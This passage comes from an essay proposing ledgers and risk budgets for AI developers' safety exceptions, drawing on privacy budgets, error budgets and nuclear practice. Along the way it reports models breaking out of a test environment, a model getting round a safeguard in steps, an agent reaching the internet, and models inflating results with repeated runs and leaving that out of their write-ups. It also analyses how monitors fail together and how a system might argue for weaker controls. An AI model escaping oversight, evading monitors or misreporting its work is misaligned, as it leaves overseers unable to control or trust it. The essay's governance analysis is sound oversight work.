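The evidence on error budgets is also limited. A Google report on how companies use them includes case studies of the oilfield company Schlumberger and the note-taking service Evernote. Such case studies can show that the method is workable, but companies that gave it up are less likely to write about it. Google's *Implementing SLOs* notes that some organisations have a target "without teeth", which nobody uses to make decisions. A better test would be to introduce error budgets in some teams before others and compare their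 outages and releases. Researchers could also tell only half the teams that they may use whatever budget is left.

### What makes each account sound

The two accounts are reliable for different reasons, and a ledger of accident risks has neither advantage:

| | Privacy loss | Service outages | Core damage risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the ledger adds up | Proven upper limits | Measured failures | Estimates from a model |
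| When the figure is available | Before the release | After the failure | Before the exception |
| How an error comes to light | Someone checks the proof or the code | Users report failures that monitoring missed | Someone finds a flaw in the model, or there is an accident |

A privacy account is sound if:

- Every answer goes through the filter. An analyst with a second route to the data can ignore the cap.
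- The software adds noise exactly as the proof assumes.
- The cap applies to the data and not to each analyst. Ten analysts with a budget of 1 each could pool their answers and reach a total loss of 10.
- The budget does not refill while old answers still reveal something about the same people.
- The cap is low enough to give useful protection.

An error budget works only if failures are frequent enough to measure within weeks and each does little harm. The monitoring has to record what users experience, and stopping releases has to make failures less frequent. Google's guidance adds that everyone concerned should accept the target, the engineers should think it achievable, and the organisation should commit in writing to acting on the result.

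Safety exceptions at a nuclear plant can meet some of these conditions. The NRC already counts accident precursors, which are much more common than accidents and usually harmless. A plant could set a budget for precursors and stop granting optional exceptions when the budget ran out. It could count precursors directly, but it would still need its risk model to estimate how likely each one was to end in core damage.

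## How an AI developer could keep an account of safety exceptions

An AI developer has nothing like a nuclear plant's risk model, so it can't calculate how much a safety exception raises the chance of an accident. But AI agents work through software that can log each action, so the developer can measure how much activity an exception covers. That measurement and a rough ranking of the developer's safeguards are enough to keep a simple ledger.

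### Exceptions in AI oversight

The smallest exception is a person's approval for an agent to take a single action that its rules normally block. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a weakness in this method, which appeared when staff tried out a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model got around a safeguard in several steps, each of which could look acceptable, but nobody would have approved the result. OpenAI paused access to the model, then restored limited access with a monitor that follows a whole task. The monitor can pause a session, and the user can let the model continue if the alarm was false. The developer's account of exceptions should include those decisions too, since someone who dismisses twenty alarms in a week may be wrong about one of them.

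A standing permission covers many actions at once. Anthropic equips its Claude models with classifiers, software that detects and blocks help with dangerous subjects such as biological weapons. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, provides for exempting trusted users from these classifiers. A vaccine researcher, for example, might need an exemption. The total risk from these exemptions grows with the number of exempt users and how much they use the model.

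Developers can also reduce monitoring or leave it off. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that the models were running "with reduced safeguards" so that testers could measure their full hacking ability. The reduced safeguards were a deliberate exception, but the lack of monitoring may not have been. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped because the company had underestimated it. OpenAI made monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs only after the breach, so a ledger of permitted departures from the rules might not have recorded the lack of monitoring. The new monitoring needs about 20% more computing power, which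 gives teams a lasting reason to ask for exceptions.

When a developer shortens its tests before a release, its ledger of safety exceptions should record which tests the team left out rather than how many days it saved. In 2025 The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had cut its safety reviews significantly since the release of GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of preparedness, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". Both the reports and his reply could be true, because an automated test may find as much in a day as a manual one does in a week.

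Finally, a developer may release a model before it meets a requirement of the developer's own framework. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to reduce the risk to acceptable levels while a model's required safeguards were not ready. A developer can also avoid this kind of exception by changing the requirement. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models to exclude sophisticated insiders. The company argued that few employees could steal a model and that the change did not significantly affect the risk. That may be right, but a ledger measured from the original standard would still show the change.

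OpenAI's rules fell behind its models in a similar way. In its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the company expected to update the document before any model reached "Critical" capability, its highest danger level. By August 2026 models were approaching or reaching that level, and OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model had met the Critical threshold for hacking. The update was not a condition of release, so no rule required anyone to approve an exception.

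### What the current frameworks record

Anthropic and OpenAI both keep records of some departures from their safeguards, but neither limits the total.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, describing the safeguards on its models. Under its policy, last updated in July 2026, the company commits either to keep to that description or to track and report noteworthy deviations, including temporary ones. The next report must also discuss how those deviations affected overall risk. The company should make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk, but the policy sets no such standard for temporary ones.

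The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report and the plans that depend on it. They then send the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board also gets quarterly updates on reports of possible violations. The policy has no separate procedure for approving a single deviation, although the officer makes judgment calls about how the policy applies.

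Each Risk Report compares current practice with the previous report, so the baseline moves. Suppose that people review every change an agent makes to Anthropic's software at the time of the first report, and that the share they review falls by 5 percentage points from each report to the next. By the eighth report, they would review only 65% of changes. Each drop might seem too small to mention. A careful author would notice the decline because every report must also assess the overall risk, and outsiders could trace it through the published reports, but nobody has to add up the changes.

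OpenAI's Preparedness Framework works one deployment at a time. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and may do so without the group's involvement. OpenAI documents the group's decisions and reasons, and the board can reverse the outcome.

The framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The last condition prevents two companies with the same rule from undercutting each other in turn. Even so, the baseline for this exception depends on what another company does.

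A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI has to write down why it considers a model's risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning. Every six months, it checks whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. If it finds that it has not followed the EU code, it must draw up a plan to fix this. These records are useful, and an exceptions ledger could also list the conditions under which an approval stops being valid. But OpenAI uses the framework to judge whether each model is acceptable, and the framework sets no limit on the total risk OpenAI has accepted.

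Google DeepMind's approach also centres on single models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists it among nine developers whose policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. Under the September 2025 version of its framework, when a model reaches such a threshold, an internal governance body must accept the model's safety case before general release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

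### Staged reviews and safety cases at OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into three stages, which are research, use by staff and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it enters the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet count on a model's training to prevent harm. Once staff use the model in their daily work, it may have access to the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code.

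Access that would be an exception during research is therefore normal at the next stage. If the ledger measures exceptions against the rules for a model's current stage, moving the model forward removes some of them from the ledger, even though what the model can do hasn't changed. The review before each move is a good time to list those exceptions and decide whether to make them permanent.

Safety cases would help a developer keep this account. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.) Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, though OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" for now. If a safety case includes the claim that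 a monitor checks every action, that claim is false while the monitor is off. Each ledger entry should therefore list the claims the exception weakens. A reviewer could then see when five small exceptions all weaken the same claim.

OpenAI also investigates every failure of a safeguard, whether or not it caused harm. Any employee can propose that the company publish an incident, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. A developer needs both these investigations and a ledger of exceptions, which records the safeguards that someone agreed to relax, because a string of incidents may show that an exception was riskier than its reviewers thought.

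### Proposals for AI risk budgets

The Delegation Risk Framework, an online collection of essays, adapts risk budgets from finance and engineering. Its overview, *Quantified Risk Budgeting*, recommends Euler allocation, a formula that banks use to divide a portfolio's risk among its parts:

RCᵢ = xᵢ × ∂R/∂xᵢ

RCᵢ, the risk contributed by part i, is the size of that part, xᵢ, times the rate at which the total risk R rises as the part grows. For example, take two unrelated investments whose values typically swing by $3 million and $4 million a year. Together they swing by √(3² + 4²), or $5 million. The formula assigns $1.8 million of this to the smaller investment and $3.2 million to the larger, so the shares add up to the total.

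The formula only works if doubling every part doubles the total risk. Safeguards that back each other up don't behave this way. With the two backups in the example, the accident rate depends on the product of their failure rates, so doubling both rates quadruples it. The formula then assigns the entire accident rate to each backup, so the shares add up to twice the true total. *Quantified Risk Budgeting* acknowledges that risk budgeting for AI would first need a measure of risk with the right mathematical property. It also calls verification the weakest link, because tests of AI systems have neither the guarantees of a formal proof nor the track record of industrial safety audits.

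A companion essay, *Exposure Cascade*, shows how a budget could pass down through a company. Whereas Banerjee and Raju divide their AI risk budget among datasets, hardware and models, this one divides it by rank:

| Level | Receives | Keeps for its own decisions | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | $5 million | $500,000 | $4.5 million |
| Chief executive | $4.5 million | $1.5 million | $3 million |
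| 5 executives | $3 million | $2 million | $1 million |
| 20 managers | $1 million | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| 200 employees | $600,000 | $600,000 | Nothing |

In the essay's example, each employee may make decisions with a total expected harm of up to $3,000, though a cautious company might allow $1,000 and a fast-moving one $7,500. An AI developer could divide an allowance among its teams in the same way, and a team that ran out would have to ask the level above. One drawback is that expected harm treats a certain loss of $3,000 the same as a one in a million chance of losing $3 billion. An employee's budget would allow either, so a developer that cares about catastrophes would need a separate limit for them. The essay doesn't report a trial.

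Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose a control that runs while an agent works. They argue that an agent can become unsafe without ever exceeding its permissions, because its behaviour drifts or because harmless actions combine into a harmful one. A single transfer of $4,800 looks normal, for example, but five in a row to the same account may be an attempt to stay below a reporting limit. Their rule allows an action x only if

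S(x) ≥ B(x) + ε

S(x) is an estimate of the agent's ability to act correctly, based on what the system can observe. B(x) is an estimated upper limit on the risk the system can't observe directly, and ε is a safety margin. B(x) has three parts, which cover changes in the agent's behaviour, unequal treatment of groups of people, and the difference between an action on its own and the same action as part of a sequence.

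This is closer to a gauge of current risk than to a budget that exceptions use up. But Marín and Chaudhary also let each automatic check tighten an earlier decision and never loosen it, a rule that would suit a ledger. Software could then suspend an exception as soon as something looked wrong, while only a person could grant one. They also cite a simulation in which agents' performance typically began to fall after about 73 interactions. If real agents change that quickly, a monthly review of the ledger would be much too slow to catch the change, so the developer would also need controls of this kind.

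Marín and Chaudhary have written software for their method and worked through two attacks on paper, but they leave measuring its performance to later work. OpenAI has tested a related idea, the monitor that follows whole tasks, by replaying a small set of situations in which its model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low severity. This supports looking at sequences of actions, at least for failures the company already knew about, but it doesn't show whether a fixed allowance leads people to make better decisions about exceptions.

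### Choosing a unit of account

To compare units, consider a developer whose agents make 500 changes to its software every day. A person reviews each change, and an automatic monitor checks it too. One team wants to skip human review on 10% of changes for 20 days. Another wants to turn the monitor off for two days. With invented figures, the four units give these results:

| Unit | Skipping review | Monitor off | What it needs | What it misses |
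|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 1 | 1 | A list of exceptions | Their size and danger |
| Exposure | 1,000 changes | 1,000 changes | Logs of activity | How much protection each check gave |
| Weighted points | 4 | 6 | Agreed weights for the checks | The actual chance of harm |
| Estimated probability | 0.2% | 0.3% | The rate of harmful changes, and how many each check catches | Dangers left out of the estimate |

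A count of exceptions is hard to dispute, but a two-day exception and a two-year exception would each add one to it. Measuring exposure corrects this, but the two requests here would still score the same because each leaves 1,000 changes without one of their checks.

The probabilities are based on the assumptions that one change in 100,000 is harmful, human reviewers catch half of the harmful changes, and the monitor independently catches 60%. With both checks working, 20% of harmful changes get through (0.5 × 0.4). Without review, 40% do, and without the monitor, 50% do. Skipping review on 1,000 changes therefore adds 1,000 × 0.00001 × (0.4 − 0.2), or a 0.2% chance that a harmful change gets through. Turning the monitor off for 1,000 changes adds 0.3%.

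Weighted points use the same comparison without the rate of harmful changes. Removing review raises the share of harmful changes that get through by 20 percentage points, and removing the monitor raises it by 30, so their weights can be 2 and 3. If harmful changes are ten times as common as assumed, the added probability of one getting through rises tenfold for both exceptions, but the weights stay correct. Points therefore suit a developer that can compare its checks but doesn't know how often its agents will try something harmful. The drawback is that the developer can't tell how much absolute risk an allowance of 10 points represents. It is about a 0.5% chance of a harmful change getting through if one change in 100,000 is harmful, and about 5% if one in 10,000 is.

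A developer can estimate the weights by planting harmful changes and seeing which checks catch them. The Preparedness Framework describes a similar test, in which testers train or imitate a hostile agent to see whether monitors detect it. If a monitor catches 60 of 100 planted changes, its true detection rate is probably between 50% and 70%, so its weight would be between 2.5 and 3.5. This range is precise enough for a ledger, provided the planted changes resemble what a real agent would do.

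The weight of each check also depends on how well the other checks work. If engineers improve the monitor until it catches 90% of harmful changes, the weight of human review falls from 2 to 0.5, because the monitor now catches most of what a reviewer would have caught. The weight of the monitor rises to 4.5. The developer therefore has to recalculate the weights after every upgrade, or the ledger will understate the risk of turning off the most important check.

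Time is a poor measure of exposure when activity varies. OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematical problem, the Navier–Stokes equations. Two days without a monitor would leave far more actions unwatched in a project of that size than in one where a single agent fixes bugs. A ledger can use days if activity is fairly steady, as in this example, but otherwise it should count actions.

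### A ledger with an allowance of 10

The developer gives itself an allowance of 10 points for any 90 consecutive days and charges each exception as follows:

cost = weight × share of activity affected × days

The team plans to skip human review on 10% of changes from day 1 to day 20, which uses 2 × 0.1 × 20 = 4 points. Engineers also plan to turn the monitor off on days 31 and 32 while they move it to new servers, which uses 3 × 1 × 2 = 6 points. Together these exceptions use the whole allowance of 10 points.

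At the end of day 10, a third team asks to let its agents install outside software without a person's approval. The weight is 1, the permission would affect 20% of activity, and the team needs it for ten days, so the cost is 2 points. The request is reasonable, and under case-by-case review it would probably pass. With the budget, there are three possibilities:

- The team can wait. On day 91, the first day of skipped reviews drops out of the 90-day window, which frees 0.2 points. Another 0.2 becomes free on each of the next 19 days. The new exception costs 0.2 points a day, so it can start on day 91.
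- The team can go to a higher authority. If a committee of the board approves the request, the ledger shows 12 points against an allowance of 10. The allowance itself should stay at 10, so that the next person to ask can see the overrun.
- The new exception can replace part of an earlier one. Reviewers have already skipped ten days of checks, which used 2 points. If they go back to reviewing every change on day 11, the other 2 points become available and the third team can start at once.

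If the teams agree to the replacement, the ledger looks like this:

| Days | Exception | Points | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | No human review of 10% of changes | 2 | 2 |
| 11–20 | Agents install outside software without approval | 2 | 4 |
| 31–32 | Monitor off | 6 | 10 |

The replacement has to happen while the earlier exception is still running. By day 40 both original exceptions would be over, so neither could be ended early, and the third team would have to wait or go to the board committee.

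Comparing requests this way is one of the main benefits of the budget. The first team has to say what ten more days without full review are worth, and someone can weigh that against what the third team would gain. Under case-by-case review, the two teams might never hear of each other's requests.

Other kinds of exception fit the same formula. If a developer releases a model before finishing a test, the exception lasts until the test is complete. A 40-day delay with a weight of 1, affecting 5% of use, takes 2 points from the allowance. A standing exemption for trusted users, with a weight of 2 and covering 1% of activity, takes 0.02 points a day, or 1.8 points every 90 days, for as long as it lasts. Approvals of single actions are too numerous for separate entries, so software could deduct a small fixed amount for each one. A real allowance would need to cover all of these.

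The ledger should also include exceptions that nobody requested. If engineers discover that a monitor has been off by mistake for 30 days, the exception comes to 90 points, nine times the allowance. Counting all 90 against the allowance would block every optional exception for up to 90 days, which gives staff a reason not to report the mistake. A better rule might be to record all the points and have the board committee decide how many should count against later requests.

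### A bar on removing every check

The engineers first wanted to move the monitor on days 15 and 16. This would have used the same 6 points, so the budget had room for it. But other staff were planning to skip human review on 10% of changes during those two days, so about 100 changes would have gone through without monitoring or human review.

For those changes, the ledger would add a weight of 2 for the missing review to a weight of 3 for the missing monitor, for a total of 5, as if the two gaps were separate. The correct weight is 8, because all harmful changes would get through instead of the usual 20%, an increase of 80 percentage points. Adding the weights understates the risk by more as the checks improve. If reviewers and the monitor each caught 90% of harmful changes, the two weights would be 0.9 each, or 1.8 in total, while the correct weight for removing both would be 9.9.

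The developer could forbid any exception that would leave a kind of action without a working check, however many points remain. This is simpler than adding a special weight for every combination. Similarly, nuclear plants may not use calculated repair deadlines when a whole safety function is lost. To apply the rule, the developer needs an up-to-date list of the checks that cover each kind of action, and should count two monitors with the same blind spot as one. In this case, the engineers can wait until day 31, when people are reviewing every change again.

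An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 shows why the last check matters. According to 日本時事新聞, an agent in training got limited access to the internet through a gap in its isolation. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. Stopping the work still took two and a half hours. If someone had turned the monitor off that day with permission, the agent could have continued for much longer before anyone noticed.

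### Who keeps the ledger

The teams that want exceptions shouldn't keep the ledger or choose the weights. After the loss of the Shuttle Columbia, investigators recommended an independent authority over waivers for the same reason. An AI developer could give the job to a small office that doesn't answer to the managers responsible for research or products. For each exception, the office would record:

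- the requirement and the kinds of action affected
- the start and end dates, with a link to any earlier exception that this one renews
- the weight, the share of activity and the resulting cost
- the checks that remain in place, and any extra precautions
- who asked for the exception, who approved it and why
- how much activity it covered in the end.

The Responsible Scaling Officer could run this office at Anthropic, and the Safety Advisory Group could run it at OpenAI. But OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without them, so requests that exceed the allowance should go to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which already oversees this work. Otherwise the person under the most pressure to release a model could also approve these requests.

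A ledger is only reliable if teams can't bypass it. The software that turns off a monitor or widens an agent's permissions should require a valid entry, and should restore the safeguard when the entry expires. OpenAI already has some of the tools for this. Its "Control Room" manages research jobs centrally and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The delay occurs because the system briefly stores the results of its permission checks. Those checks could also look for a current ledger entry. Agents should have at most read access to the ledger, since an agent that could edit it could give itself permission.

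Someone outside the company should compare the ledger with what happened. For example, an assessor could pick ten days at random, look for hours in which a monitor produced no output, and check that each gap has an entry. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development work, which would make this easier. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessors' access appears much more restricted than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised. Assessors checking a ledger would need its entries, the raw logs and the freedom to choose which days to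 examine.

The developer could also publish the totals. Anthropic's Risk Reports already have a section on deviations from earlier practice, where the company could report how many points it used, how often it exceeded the allowance and who approved the excess. These figures would reveal little about how the safeguards work, but they would let outsiders see whether exceptions were becoming more common, as long as the company also published any change to how it weights exceptions.

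## Where risk accounting fails for AI

A developer's staff could keep a careful, honest ledger of safety exceptions and still end up with a total that means little. The ledger relies on six assumptions: someone can estimate the risks, failures are independent, people can keep up with the number of requests, the requester doesn't try to influence the accounting, the system stays the same, and some chance of loss is acceptable. Each is harder to defend for AI agents than for a reactor's diesel generators.

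### Estimates that share an error

Suppose a developer allows exceptions to add up to a 1% chance of a serious accident each year. If every estimate is ten times too low, the true added risk is about 10% by the time the recorded total reaches 1% and the developer stops granting exceptions. An auditor who checks the sums will find nothing wrong, because they are correct. Nuclear engineers can also underestimate risks, but they can keep the error small by using decades of failure records for pumps and generators.

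Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop of 22 experts to explain why AI developers can't simply copy probabilistic risk assessment from the nuclear industry. The method requires a list of the ways a system can fail. Engineers can write one for a reactor, but an AI agent that works in an open-ended environment may fail in ways nobody has thought of. A risk model of AI therefore covers only some of the possible accidents, and its total may be a lower bound. Nobody can check that total against outcomes, because the disasters being modeled haven't happened and records of near misses are poor.

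Jackson and colleagues point out that a lower bound may be adequate for deciding which safeguard to improve first, while enforcing a threshold may require a cautious upper estimate. A risk budget needs both kinds of estimate, since reviewers use it to compare requests and to cap the total risk. Current methods are better suited to comparing requests. Two risk models might produce estimates of expected damage that differ tenfold and still both rank turning off a monitor as worse than skipping a review.

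The main attempt to adapt the nuclear method is *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). In the method Jackson and colleagues describe, assessors examine a system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace how each could lead to harm, place each risk in a band and record their assumptions. This makes the search for hazards more thorough, but bands are hard to add up. If a band runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, ten exceptions in it could add between 0.1% and 1% to the total risk, so a cautious budget would have to count each one at the top of the band. Jackson and colleagues accept that the most dependable numerical assurances about advanced AI will be those that can be proved, as with the privacy filters.

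When data are missing, modellers ask experts, and some now ask AI models to stand in for the experts. Jackson and colleagues warn that this is circular, because the estimates come from the same kind of system being assessed. Asking several models may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. Each pair's errors had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together. At a correlation of 0.78, averaging three equally good forecasts cuts the typical error by only 8%, compared with 42% if the errors were independent. The true correlation may differ somewhat, since the models had probably seen some of the answers in training.

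The best reply to the objection that risk estimates may be too low is to add a safety margin. *Quantified Risk Budgeting* cites pharmacology, which uses factors of 100 to 1,000 to allow for uncertainty. A developer that thinks its estimates could be ten times too low can stop granting exceptions when the recorded total reaches 0.1%, which would keep the true risk near 1%. This means refusing more requests, and someone still has to guess how wrong the estimates might be. But case-by-case review would rely on the same bad estimates and set no limit on the total risk.

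### Copies and relatives of one model

Suppose an accident requires an agent to do five unusual things in a row, and analysts give each a 10% chance. If the five are independent, the chance of all of them is 1 in 100,000. If they all depend on one underlying ability, an agent that can do the first can do the rest, and the chance is 1 in 10. Jackson and colleagues found that most current risk models of AI assume independence and that this is "rarely justified", because an AI system's abilities tend to improve together. Correcting the assumption takes a lot of data, because any two parameters in a risk model might be related. Five parameters make ten pairs, and ten parameters make 45.

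The safeguards may fail together too. A developer may run thousands of copies of one model, and an input that misleads one copy will probably mislead the rest. If the monitor is another copy, it may miss the problem for the same reason. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system with 21 AI agents that each use a different method, and warns that a shared base model can turn this apparent variety into "a single hidden bet".

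An obvious remedy is to buy the monitor from another company. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, give reason to doubt that this is enough. They took multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly and checked how often the models had picked the same wrong answer:

| Data | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
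| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

After the researchers controlled for accuracy and other factors, models from the same company agreed only about 2 percentage points more often on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. More accurate models also shared more of their errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a different measure. If the trend continues, monitors will become more likely to repeat an agent's mistakes as people come to rely more on monitors.

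These studies used exam questions and models that developers have since replaced, so they don't show how often two of today's monitors would miss the same harmful action. Suppose each of two monitors misses 10% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, 1% get past both. If half of what one misses also escapes the other, 5% do. A ledger based on independence would then overstate the added risk of turning off one monitor, recording an increase of 9 percentage points when the real increase is 5. The more serious error would be in the baseline, because even with both monitors on, the system was letting through five times as many harmful actions as the developer believed.

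The developer can measure this overlap by testing both monitors on the same planted actions and counting those that both miss. A person should mark the results. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, the marking model overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked as correct any wrong answer it would have given itself.

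The developer can also use safeguards that don't depend on a language model. A fixed rule that blocks network connections can fail, but a misleading argument won't make it fail. *The Self Driving Portfolio* recommends a similar mixture for investment, with models from several companies alongside deterministic software.

### Ten thousand approvals a day

If each approval of an agent's action carries a one in a million chance of an accident, 10,000 approvals add up to 1%. An agent system that needs 10,000 approvals a day would use up a 1% annual risk budget on the first day. After a year at that rate, the chance of at least one accident would be about 97%.

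The budget would last the whole year only if each approval carried a risk of no more than 1 in 365 million. Nobody could confirm such a figure from experience. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below 1 in N, a tester needs about 3N trials without a failure. Here that means about 1.1 billion approvals, which would take about 300 years at the same pace.

People also get worse at reviewing requests as the number of requests grows. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask its user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Because most commands are harmless, that rate doesn't prove carelessness,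 so the company ran an experiment.

An outside firm paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study without telling them which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5% refused when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier, which checks each command in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

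Anthropic makes the classifier and wanted to show that it was safe to rely on. The testers also weren't risking their own work, so engineers working on real systems may be more careful. However, data from real use are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety software had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. A model graded the harm, so these figures are less certain than the experiment's.

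The experiment also measured how much one safeguard adds to another, which is rarely done. The classifier missed 116 commands, and people caught only six of those. Adding human approval to the classifier would therefore raise the number of commands stopped to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6% of the total. People catch 13.6% on their own, and a risk budget that assigned a risk to skipping human approval based on that figure would overstate the value of approval more than twentyfold while the classifier was running. Turning off the classifier but keeping human approval would let through another 800 commands, or 76% of the total.

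But the classifier can't keep this volume within budget either. Suppose one command in a million is dangerous. At 10,000 commands a day, that makes 3.65 dangerous commands a year. At the miss rates in the experiment, about 3.2 of them would get past human reviewers and 0.4 would get past the classifier. To let through only 0.01 a year, the safeguards would have to catch 99.7% of dangerous commands.

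A better answer is to ask people fewer, larger questions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but 3% of single commands. Some of those rejections are surely a matter of taste, but people evidently read the plans. The developer can also limit what a command can do. If an agent works in a sandbox, a sealed environment where its mistakes can't reach anything important, most commands need no approval and no entry in the ledger. Anthropic concedes that sandboxes take a lot of upkeep, because someone has to configure each new ability.

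Claude Code also has a small budget for refusals. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session and the agent can't make progress, the software goes back to asking the user for approval. User approval was by far the weaker check in the experiment. A user who hasn't been approving commands all day may be more alert than the testers were, but Anthropic didn't test that.

### Requests that come with good arguments

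Under case-by-case review, a reviewer has to find something wrong with a request to refuse it. Suppose an AI system asks for wider network access and gives clear, accurate reasons. The reviewer can't fault them and approves the request. The next week the system asks for a shorter review, again with good reasons. If the system argues better than the reviewer, the safeguards can only get weaker.

Once a risk budget is used up, the reviewer can refuse a further relaxation without refuting the case for it, and a better argument doesn't change the answer. This is the main reason to use a budget with AI systems, and it doesn't assume that the system is dishonest. Each request may be justified and the total still too risky, or a request may have a flaw that neither side can see.

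Refusing good requests means losing their benefits. Suppose a system makes 50 requests in a year, and five have a serious flaw that reviewers miss, so case-by-case review approves all 50. If each request uses 1 point of a 10-point budget, reviewers can approve only ten, of which one is flawed on average (more, if the system submits its riskiest requests first). The budget then blocks four flawed requests and 36 good ones, which is worthwhile if the harm from a flawed request is more than nine times the benefit of a good one. That is likely for access to a developer's most sensitive systems, but unlikely for permission to fix a spelling mistake.

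The weakness of a risk budget is that it gives a capable AI system more to argue about than the exceptions themselves. The system may argue that an exception should be charged less, that the budget should be reset, or that the limit should be raised. Winning one of these arguments gains it more than getting any single request approved. If reviewers agree to halve every charge, the developer will take on twice as much risk, and the ledger will still show it within the limit.

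Recent models have given misleading accounts of their own work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing time to invent a training method. Epoch AI then compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Fable's achieved none. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, so that chance would make a useless method look better. Their working notes show they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

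Owen and Bye can't tell whether the models meant to cheat or were confused. The difference matters little for a ledger, because a person has to check every claim either way. A separate study, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, found that agents ignored explicit rules on how long to explore, how often to get their work reviewed and how long a paper could be. Neither study asked a model to assess the risk of its own request, so nobody knows how a model would behave when the result decided its permissions. But both studies are a good reason not to let an agent report its own use of an allowance.

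The repeated runs suggest that the ledger office should decide in advance how many estimates of an exception's risk it wants, and use them all. If independent estimates of the same risk typically differ by a factor of two, the lowest of ten will be about a third of the median, even if every estimator was honest.

The rule that teams shouldn't set their own charges applies to AI systems too, and it should also cover the reset date and the size of the allowance. OpenAI's training guidelines contain some useful procedures for this. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 卜 explains that after one team writes its safety case, someone from another team must look for flaws in it and write a dissent with an independent view of the risk. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the training run. The same procedure would suit a proposal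 to raise an allowance, and the veto would mean that persuading most of the reviewers isn't enough.

The outside assessors who now work inside OpenAI could provide another check. OpenAI's rules for them cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. The developer should be careful about using AI to decide how much of the risk budget each exception uses, since a copy of the requesting model, or a closely related model, may share its errors and overrate its work.

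A good argument can still sway the people who set the allowance, but they face one a few times a year rather than thousands of times a day, with weeks to think and opponents paid to look for flaws. A change in the allowance could also take effect only in the next period, so that no team or agent could use it to win approval for a request that reviewers had just refused.

### A new model under an old ledger

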